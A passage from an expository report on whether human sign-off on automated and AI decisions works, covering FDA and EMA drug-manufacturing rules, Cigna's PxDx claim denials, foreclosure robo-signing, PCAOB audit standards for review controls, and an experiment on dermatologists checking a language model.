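The exclusion of generative AI may not last. Paris reports that many commenters objected to banning a specific technology and preferred rules based on risk. EMA held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked experts how much human oversight companies would still need with technical guardrails in place, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions,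 no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If the final text allows language models, the provisions on operators will matter much more, because the same input may then produce different outputs and testing the model in advance will establish less.

### The Purolea letter

In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had let AI write its manufacturing documents. The agency sent the company a warning letter on April 2, 2026. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

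According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company's owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules, not for using AI to create them. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

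The inspectors found that the company had never carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended product. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent never told her. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

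Supporters of recorded approval can fairly cite this case, because no named person had approved the documents and so nobody at the company had taken responsibility for whether they were right. But a signature alone would not have helped much. An owner who did not know that process validation was compulsory would probably not have noticed that it was missing from a procedure, and could have signed every page in good faith. The FDA's remedy works only if the person in the quality unit knows the rules better than the AI does.

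The letter is also limited as a test of AI review because the company had other problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had told the FDA that it was stopping production.

### Person or algorithm: securities and lending

When a trade looks like manipulation, securities regulators may not know whether a person or a program decided on it, a problem that drug inspectors mostly don't have. Under MiFID II, the EU's main body of securities trading law, investment firms report their transactions to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires separate fields in these reports for the person or program that made the investment decision within the firm and for the one responsible for executing it.

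A firm identifies a person by a national identifier, such as an identity card or passport number. It must give each algorithm a unique code and use that code consistently. The field for who decided on a trade applies only when the firm itself makes the decision, either on its own account or under a client's mandate to manage the money. With these identifiers, a regulator can find every trade that one algorithm decided on over several months, or compare a trader's own decisions with those of the algorithms she runs.

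The format allows only one answer in each field. Suppose an algorithm proposes buying a share, a portfolio manager accepts the proposal after a glance, and a second algorithm splits the order into small pieces. The firm has to decide who had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. It might name the manager for the decision and the second algorithm for the execution. The report would then omit the first algorithm and the fact that the manager was reviewing a proposal, and the regulator would need the firm's internal records to find out about them.

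American credit-scoring guidance makes better use of the reviewer's disagreements. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that had lenders track overrides of their scoring models. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override rejects one who scored above it. Lenders were to track how many of each they made and why, and how the low-side loans performed.

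Recorded approvals are most useful when they are compared with what happened afterwards. Say a bank's loan officers approve 200 applicants who score below the cutoff, and 4% of them default. If applicants just above the cutoff default at the same rate, the officers seem to be picking up something the score leaves out. If 12% of the 200 default instead, the bank has reason to limit the officers' discretion.

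A bank can compare an officer's decision with repayment only for approved loans, because it never learns whether the applicants the officer turned down would have repaid. Override reports also leave out cases where the officer agreed with a bad score, which are the errors the officer missed.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Apart from the tracking of loan outcomes and the draft clause on operators, these rules mostly establish who approved what, and rest on the assumption that the approver checked it. Part 11 lists "review" as a possible meaning of a signature but does not define what a reviewer must do. It also makes repeated signing quick, because the first signature in a session requires at least two components, such as a user name and a password, but later ones in the same session require only one.

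A reviewer in a quality unit could sign forty batch records in ten minutes, and all forty signatures would be valid. He would be breaking a separate rule that requires him to review the records for compliance, but an inspector could not tell that from any single record. She would have to compare the signing times or find an error in a record he had approved. For this reason, financial auditors ask for evidence of the review itself as well as the signature.

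## The case against relying on case-by-case sign-off

Critics of case-by-case sign-off think a reviewer who signs forty batch records in ten minutes isn't necessarily bad at his job, because most people in his position would end up doing much the same. They also think the signatures do harm, because an organisation that can point to them has less reason to fix or drop a faulty system.

Green (2022) gives the fullest version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that set out what role people should play when governments use algorithms.

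| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law, GDPR | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | A Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing | People often reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely help |

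Those ingredients are the power to override the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to other relevant factors. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, and tend to do so badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the algorithm's output.

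He traces much of this to a mismatch in the job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

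Green says the vast majority of the research suggests that reviewers don't reliably catch errors, but he notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A medical director who has the discharge notes can at least check them. The argument is therefore strongest where the reviewer has only a score and his own intuition.

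### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second charge is that oversight rules legitimise algorithms that agencies should not be using. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The state's Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it let judges use them in sentencing, provided that each score came with a list of known concerns and the judge exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

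Green finds this circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change some, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do so. The court avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, addressing first whether the use is acceptable at all, then how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. A reliable algorithm could make rule-bound decisions mostly alone, and Green warns that too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. Agencies should not use an unreliable algorithm for decisions that need discretion. In intermediate cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that adding the algorithm improved their decisions.

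Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that human reviewers could do the job before relying on them. It could begin with cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople, repeat them with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

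Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof, because everyone would assume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. Green doesn't want algorithms to run unattended. He is close to the view that a review counts only when someone has tested it, but he wants the test before launch, when the agency can still decide against the system. Testing first delays the launch, and a laboratory result may not last. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifts over time.

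### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to junior staff. Elish (2019) had made a broader version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

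In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car, including automatic braking, did not work while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The system's three vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

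A log of review events can make this worse. It records the name of the doctor who approved a denial, but usually not the names of the executives who chose the model and set the doctor's workload. An insurer could also log those decisions and who made them.

Elish expects moral crumple zones, where the blame falls on operators, mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, but by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Errors in claims or loans usually come to light slowly and in large numbers, which makes it harder to blame one employee.

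### Foreclosure affidavits in 2010

In many US states, a lender needs a court order to take a home whose owner has stopped paying the mortgage. The servicer, which collects the payments, files an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge of the records, to the amount owed. If the owner doesn't contest the case, a judge may decide it from the filed documents alone.

In depositions that became public in 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month. He did not check most of their contents, and no notary watched him sign. At that rate, he had less than a minute for each document in a 160-hour working month. Similar testimony emerged about other large servicers, and the press called the practice "robo-signing". GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September. In 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement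 with the federal government and 49 states.

An affidavit is about as strong as a sign-off can be. It names the signer, who swears to it under penalty of perjury, and the court relies on it. The signers still didn't read the files, because their employers had organised the work so that nobody could.

Most of the unread affidavits may still have supported the right outcome. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 servicers for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. In a few cases the foreclosure should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was on active military duty or had just filed for bankruptcy. A signer who checked for such circumstances could have caught these cases. The regulators did not analyse full payment histories, so they may have missed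 borrowers whom a servicer had wrongly recorded as behind.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that qualify each one for payment. The software approves payment if the codes on a claim match the list, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director to sign the denial.

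In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in all. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

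Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Having a doctor properly review each one would have cost more than Cigna saved. For claims this small, the realistic alternatives were to pay them all or to use the list to deny claims without individual review.

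Cigna could not count on patients to reveal the errors, since it estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that his physician had ordered for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

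Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient goes without care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial, and would reverse the denial on appeal if they received evidence that the test was necessary. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

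Even by Cigna's account, the doctors mostly looked at the same codes and policy that the software had already compared. This review adds little except a signature when the codes are enough to settle a claim, and when they aren't, as in van Terheyden's case, the doctor needs the patient's records. Cigna's best defence is probably that codes do settle most of these claims, but then it should have to show that the list is right, which it can't do by having a doctor sign each denial.

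The main lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is in federal court in California. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six patients from the case but, according to Courthouse News, let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. Mondaq explains that the plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary, so Cigna could not use its general discretion to justify leaving the decision to an algorithm. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

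By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the patients until October 29 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to reply. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

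Both suits are against the company, not its doctors, so the blame has not fallen on the nearest operator in the way Elish would fear. But ProPublica named individual medical directors, and van Terheyden's denial letter had a doctor's name on it.

### Overseeing the system

The main alternative is to check how the system performs overall and hold a senior person accountable for the results. An insurer using a system like PxDx would track how often outside reviewers overturn its denials for each test on the list. Because so few patients appeal, it would also pay doctors, without giving them a quota, to read the full records for a random sample of the other denials. A named executive would be responsible for the list, receive the results, and have to suspend any entry whose error rate exceeded a preset limit.

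Clinical laboratories have used autoverification for decades. Software releases a test result without human review if it passes a set of written rules. For a blood potassium test, the rules might require that the analyser has passed its quality checks, that the sample shows no sign of burst red cells (which leak potassium), that the value is within set limits, and that it has not jumped since the patient's last test. The software sends a normal reading of 4.1 straight to the ward, but holds a reading of 6.9, which can be life-threatening, for a technologist, who may rerun the sample or call the ward.

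ISO 15189 (2022), the international standard for medical laboratories, sets conditions for releasing results automatically. The laboratory must validate the release rules before using them, review them regularly, and check them again after any change that could affect them. It must be able to suspend automatic release quickly. It must also be able to identify which results the software held for a person and, where appropriate, who reviewed them and when.

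Much like the laboratory software, PxDx lets ordinary claims through and sends the exceptions to an expert. But a technologist investigates the held result, whereas Cigna's doctors, according to ProPublica's sources, signed the exceptions in batches. Laboratories can also often measure the same sample again. They are less able to catch errors that look normal. If a nurse mislabels a tube and the reading is 4.1, the software releases the result, although a technologist who saw only the number would probably do the same.

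A pilot in Utah phases out case-by-case sign-off as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the state-approved program, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

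The number of patients in each stage roughly limits what that stage can establish. If a physician finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That limit is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits assume that the physician notices every error, and they double if the physician catches only half. A pilot that uses human review to decide when to reduce that review therefore also needs a measure of how many errors the reviewer misses.

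Some financial regulators have also begun to doubt that a person needs to be involved in every decision. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. In June the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI (*FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, Investment Week, 2026). In October, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) reported that the FSB had outlined a framework for AI governance. Banks must still follow any law that requires a person to review a particular decision.

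It is also unclear what accountability would require of an executive. Under British rules, named senior managers answer to regulators for their part of a financial firm. In October the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The lawyer David Rundle argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Unless regulators say what evidence a manager must have seen, she could sign off on a whole system as carelessly as a doctor signs off on a claim.

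### What sampling misses

The medical director in the earlier example reads a random sample of 50 of the week's 1,000 denials, so each wrong denial has a one-in-twenty chance of being read. On average, a given kind of error will have happened twenty times by the time the director first sees it. If it affects one denial in 10,000, that takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. A director who reviewed every denial before it went out, and caught only one error in ten, would still have stopped two of those twenty.

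An insurer that finds an error by sampling decisions can correct the rule that caused it and prevent the same error in other cases. A doctor who overrides a single denial helps only that patient, unless someone studies the overrides. Monitoring may also reveal a frequent error within days, but it can't undo the harm already done. Green makes a similar complaint about laws that let people ask for human review only after a machine has decided. Many people don't know they can ask, and those who do may wait a long time for a remedy.

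So it makes sense to keep the checkpoint where an error would be severe or hard to reverse, and to give the reviewer enough time to use it. Most PxDx claims are for tests that cost a few hundred dollars and that the patient has already had. If the plans and state law allowed it, Cigna could reasonably use a well-tested list to decide these claims and check a sample of the decisions, as long as it repaid the patients it had wrongly denied. The same approach would be reckless for prior authorization of a cancer drug.

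## The auditors' view: a signature is not evidence that a review worked

An organisation that has a person review decisions still needs to find out whether the review works. Financial auditors have long experience of this, because companies often rely on a manager to review and approve figures before they go into the published accounts. Auditors call this a management review control. Examples include a finance chief comparing each month's spending with the budget and a bank manager checking the loan losses a model predicts.

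The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of American public companies and inspects their work. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that verifying sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". A valid signature on a batch record at least shows a drug inspector who approved the batch, but an auditor who finds one on a management review still has to do most of the work of testing whether the review was effective.

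### The binding standard and the staff's advice

The alert is non-binding staff guidance on a standard that binds auditors, then called Auditing Standard No. 5 and now AS 2201. The standard's title is the same, and its paragraphs on testing controls are still numbered 42 to 45. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) repeats the alert's sentence about sign-off word for word, so the staff still held this view nearly eleven years later.

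American law requires public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. The larger ones must also get their auditor's opinion on it, and AS 2201 governs how the auditor reaches that opinion. The auditor has to test each important control in two ways:

- Design effectiveness: could the control prevent or detect a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed?
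- Operating effectiveness: do people actually carry it out that way, and does the person responsible have the authority and competence to do it well?

The standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they produce. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough on its own, and riskier controls need stronger evidence.

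### Testing a bank's review of its loan losses

Every quarter a bank has to estimate how much of its lending it will not get back. When this estimate, called the allowance for credit losses, rises, reported profit falls. At a hypothetical bank, a model produces the figures and the head of credit risk reviews them before they go into the accounts. She compares the total with last quarter's and investigates any change of more than 10%. The auditor treats any error of $12 million or more as material.

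An auditor who follows the alert would examine her review roughly in this order:

1. The error it should catch. The allowance might be too low because the model uses old property values, underestimates defaults or leaves out a group of loans. An auditor who notes only that "the allowance may be wrong" cannot tell whether the review deals with any of these.
2. The reviewer's competence and authority. She has to understand the model well enough to challenge it, and be able to hold back a figure she doesn't believe.
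3. The information she uses. She works from a report that the bank's software produces. If the report omits one branch's loans, she will miss them however carefully she reads, so the auditor has to test the report or the controls over it.
4. The threshold for investigation. The auditor compares it with the size of a material error.
5. The steps she took. The auditor picks a past quarter, obtains the information she had, repeats her comparison and sees whether he finds the same differences.
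6. How she resolved the differences. If the modelling team told her that the allowance fell because the economy had improved, the auditor looks for evidence that she checked this, and that the bank corrected any error she found.

Steps 1 to 4 mostly test the design of the review, while steps 5 and 6 test how it operates. A well-kept review event would help with several of these steps, but the fields listed earlier omit the threshold the reviewer applied and the figure the reviewer expected to see, both of which this auditor needs. A bank that wants an auditor to rely on its review log should add them.

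### A threshold too coarse for the error

Say that commercial property prices have dropped, but the model still uses last year's valuations.

| $ millions | Last quarter | Model's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Credit cards | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Commercial property | 60 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 200 | 198 | 216 |

The model's total is $18 million too low, one and a half times what the auditor considers material. The head of credit risk sees that the total has fallen from $200 million to $198 million. Her threshold for investigating a change is $20 million, so she signs without investigating. She has followed the procedure exactly and the record of her review is complete and accurate, so the fault is in the design of the review.

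The bank could set a lower threshold, apply it to each portfolio, and give the reviewer a better comparison than last quarter's figures. Suppose its analysts make their own rough estimate from late payments and current property prices, and arrive at $55 million for mortgages, $82 million for cards and $77 million for commercial property, or $214 million in all.

| She compares the model with | Level | Threshold | Difference she sees | Does she find the error? |
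|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | Total | $20 million | $2 million | No |
| Last quarter | Commercial property | $5 million | None | No |
| Analysts' estimate | Total | $20 million | $16 million | No |
| Analysts' estimate | Commercial property | $5 million | $17 million | Yes |

Lowering the threshold alone makes things slightly worse. She would investigate mortgages, which are correct but fell by $6 million, and pass commercial property because it hasn't moved. She finds the error only with both changes. Even then, three differences of just under $5 million in the same direction could total almost $15 million. A threshold of $4 million would close that gap if the analysts' estimate were exactly right, but it would also require more investigations.

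### The six factors of precision

Auditors use "precision" for how small an error a review can be expected to catch. The PCAOB alert lists six factors that affect it.

| Factor | A review is more precise when | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Its purpose is to find errors, not just to explain changes | She asks whether the figure is right, as well as why it moved |
| Level of aggregation | It looks at detail | She checks each portfolio instead of the total |
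| Consistency | People perform it routinely | She does it every quarter, including the busy ones |
| Correlation to the relevant assertion | It bears directly on the claim in the accounts that might be wrong | Confirming that every loan exists reveals little about who will repay |
| Predictability of expectations | The reviewer can forecast the figure closely | The analysts' estimate is a better guide than last quarter |
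| Criteria for investigation | The threshold is well below a material error | $4 million is better than $20 million |

Predictability is probably the hardest to improve. The alert's example covers routine expenses such as wages and utilities at four branches, where last year's figures are a reasonable guide. The staff warn that comparisons with a budget or forecast may not be precise enough for more complex accounts, and that the auditor may then have to test other controls. At the bank, those might include regular tests of the model against actual defaults. Someone reviewing an AI system's decisions one by one has a similar difficulty, because she often doesn't know what to expect until she has read the file.

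### Why a clean year proves little

Under AS 2201, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works merely from finding no errors in the accounts. There may have been no errors for the control to catch.

If the bank's model makes a material error in one quarter out of ten, and the review catches nothing, the chance of a year without an error in the accounts is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the review catches 80% of such errors, the chance rises to 0.98⁴, or 92%. A clean year is likely in both cases, so it is only weak evidence that the review works. The auditor may also have missed an error.

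Finding an error is much more informative. An $18 million mistake that got past the head of credit risk is strong evidence that her review is not precise enough. Auditors do not always draw this conclusion. The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) describes an audit team that judged a control effective although it had missed an error larger than the team's own materiality limit.

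Repeating the review has a limit too. A quarterly review gives the auditor at most four cases a year. If none of them contained an error, he can show that the manager followed her steps, but not that she would have noticed a mistake. To measure how often she catches errors, he would need errors deliberately planted in the material she reviews.

### What inspectors found

The staff wrote the alert because auditors were accepting weak evidence. In 2010, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits that covered both the accounts and internal control, at eight large firms. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control, and in 39 of those 46 it also lacked enough for its opinion on the accounts. The PCAOB put the share of unsupported internal-control opinions at about 22% the following year.

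Management reviews were among the controls the firms most often had trouble testing, particularly reviews of loan-loss allowances and revenue. One team tested a review by reading meeting notes to confirm that the right people had attended and discussed certain balances. At another company, the finance chief and controller reviewed differences from the budget, but the company had no threshold for when managers had to explain a difference in writing. Some auditors treated evidence that a review had happened as proof that it worked. They only asked the reviewer about the review, or looked for evidence that the reviewer had acknowledged doing it.

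The problem persisted. In their update on the 2023 inspections, PCAOB staff reported that the most common deficiency in the testing of internal control involved controls with a review element. In one example, the auditors had not looked at what the reviewer did to judge whether the assumptions behind a valuation were reasonable. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) repeats the example and estimates that 39% of all inspected audits had at least one unsupported opinion in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

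The four largest firms did much better in the newest reports, which cover inspections in 2025. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm and found unsupported opinions in eight at KPMG (the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026)), six at PwC (*PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026)), and three each at EY (*Ernst & Young LLP* (2026)) and Deloitte (*2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026)). In total, 20 of the 256 audits, or 8%, had unsupported opinions, compared with 20% a year earlier. For the six largest firms, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, reports an average of 13%, down from 26%.

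These rates are not directly comparable with the 15% from 2010, because they include audits with an unsupported opinion on either the accounts or internal control, while the 2010 rate covers internal control alone. KPMG's report allows a closer comparison. In four of the 56 KPMG audits that covered internal control (7%), the firm had not sufficiently tested the design or operation of controls it had chosen to test, down from eight of 58 the year before. Testing of controls was also the most common problem at EY and among the most common at PwC.

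It is unclear how much of the improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suggests that inspectors' superiors may have removed findings, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. Results elsewhere give some reason for caution, as audit regulators around the world reported findings in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

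These figures don't measure how often companies' own reviews fail. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, and an auditor who tested a control badly may still have been right that it worked. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that the findings are not meant as a full assessment of an audit firm. The figures do show that professional auditors, who know their work may be inspected, have often failed to collect good evidence about human review.

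### The cost of writing down a judgment

Companies object that auditors ask for too much paperwork. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with those companies' audit teams. The Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation linked to finance executives paid for the study.

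Most interviewees thought the law on internal control had improved financial reporting. But the companies said that auditors wanted a record of every piece of data, discussion and step in a review. Each explanation of a difficult judgment led to more questions, which required more explanation. The companies also complained that expectations kept changing although the standards had not, and that they sometimes had to redo the paperwork after a review was over. Smaller companies found the cost hardest to bear.

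The auditors replied that they were under pressure themselves. They expect PCAOB inspectors to assume that an undocumented judgment was never made. When a company does not supply the record, the auditors feel they have to create one. An inspector's comment on one audit can spread through a firm's manuals and training to all its clients, so non-binding staff views can have much the same effect as rules.

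Neither side argues that a signature alone shows a review worked. Fogarty and colleagues write that a reviewer's initials show that she saw a document, but not how well she reviewed it. They recommend that auditors and companies agree in advance on what evidence is needed, and that auditors sit in on the meetings where managers make the judgments. Sitting in could work well for a bank's quarterly loan-loss meeting, provided the managers don't decide everything beforehand, but it would be impractical for a medical director who reviews a thousand denials a week.

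The companies are right that a longer explanation does not make a judgment better, but some useful records take little effort to keep. If the head of credit risk enters the figure she expects before she sees the model's, the software can save her figure, the threshold, and every difference between the two figures that exceeds the threshold. An auditor could learn more from those numbers than from several pages the head of credit risk wrote afterwards to justify her approval.

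### Other standards for testing controls

Outside the United States, many auditors follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 330, which does not require a separate opinion on internal control, so an auditor may never test a particular review. An auditor who wants to rely on the review has to find out who performed it, how, and how consistently. Under ISA 330, an absence of detected errors is not evidence that a control works.

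In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant compares the controls of a service provider, such as a cloud host or an insurance claims processor, with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and results.

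An insurer that buys an AI claims service should ask for a Type 2 report and read what the accountant tested. If the accountant inspected a sample of decisions for a recorded approval and did nothing more, the report shows only that people signed. The insurer should also check that the examination covered the "processing integrity" criteria, on whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, because the provider can leave them out.

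Companies themselves commonly use the 2013 framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations. They use it to assess whether the whole system of control works, including senior management's attitude and the company's own monitoring.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it asks about a human review |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2201 | Auditors who give opinions on American public companies' internal control | Could it catch a material error, and did a competent person perform it as designed? |
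| Alert 11 | Nobody; it is staff guidance | How precise is it, and what is the evidence beyond a signature? |
| ISA 330 | Auditors in countries that have adopted the international standards | If the auditor relies on it, how, how consistently and by whom was it applied? |
| SOC 2 | The accountant, once a company chooses to have the examination | Did it help to meet the chosen criteria? |
| COSO framework | Nobody by itself | Does it work as part of the company's system of control? |

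### When the reviewer is checking an AI system

The PCAOB has recently addressed companies' use of AI mostly through its inspection priorities. In 2024 a special team of inspectors looked at how auditors assess this use, according to the PCAOB staff. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities* lists companies' use of technology such as AI among the subjects for 2025, but the special team focused mainly on other subjects that year, including audit work sent to offshore centres and cash flow statements. Auditors can learn from such priorities where inspectors will look, but not what evidence will satisfy them.

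For now, auditors have to rely mostly on the general rules, which apply fairly well. An AI model's output is computer-generated information, so an auditor who relies on a person's review of it must also test whether the output is complete and accurate. Inspectors already apply this to loan-loss models. In 2023, according to the PCAOB report on KPMG, they criticised the firm's testing of controls over credit-loss allowances, including controls for validating models.

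The timing of a test also matters, because auditors often test a control during the year and then update their evidence at year end. For riskier controls, asking whether anything has changed is unlikely to be enough. If the bank replaces its model in October, an August test of the manager's review is little evidence of how well she checks the new one.

Fogarty and colleagues found that some companies are exploring whether software could flag unusual figures before a manager reviews them. This can make a review more precise, but only if the software and the model under review use different information. If the bank's warning system also used last year's property values, it would calculate the same $60 million for commercial property and raise no alarm.

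Auditors of financial statements also look for errors that matter to investors, which may not be the ones that matter to the people affected. If an insurer wrongly denied 10,000 patients' claims of $350 each, its accounts would understate its costs by $3.5 million. An auditor could reasonably call that immaterial for a company that earns billions and accept the medical director's review as effective.

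## Do reviewers catch automated errors? Controlled experiments

An auditor who repeats a manager's review rarely learns whether the manager would notice a mistake. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose correct answers they already know. They show reviewers a mix of right and wrong automated proposals and count how many of each kind they accept. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can establish the correct answer.

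### Doctors checking language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI.

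When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. That looks like a catch rate, but it leaves out the cases in which both were wrong at the start. The published counts allow a fuller calculation:

| Physician's final answer | CORA wrong (92 answers) | CORA right (644 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 | 577 |
| Wrong | 61 | 67 |

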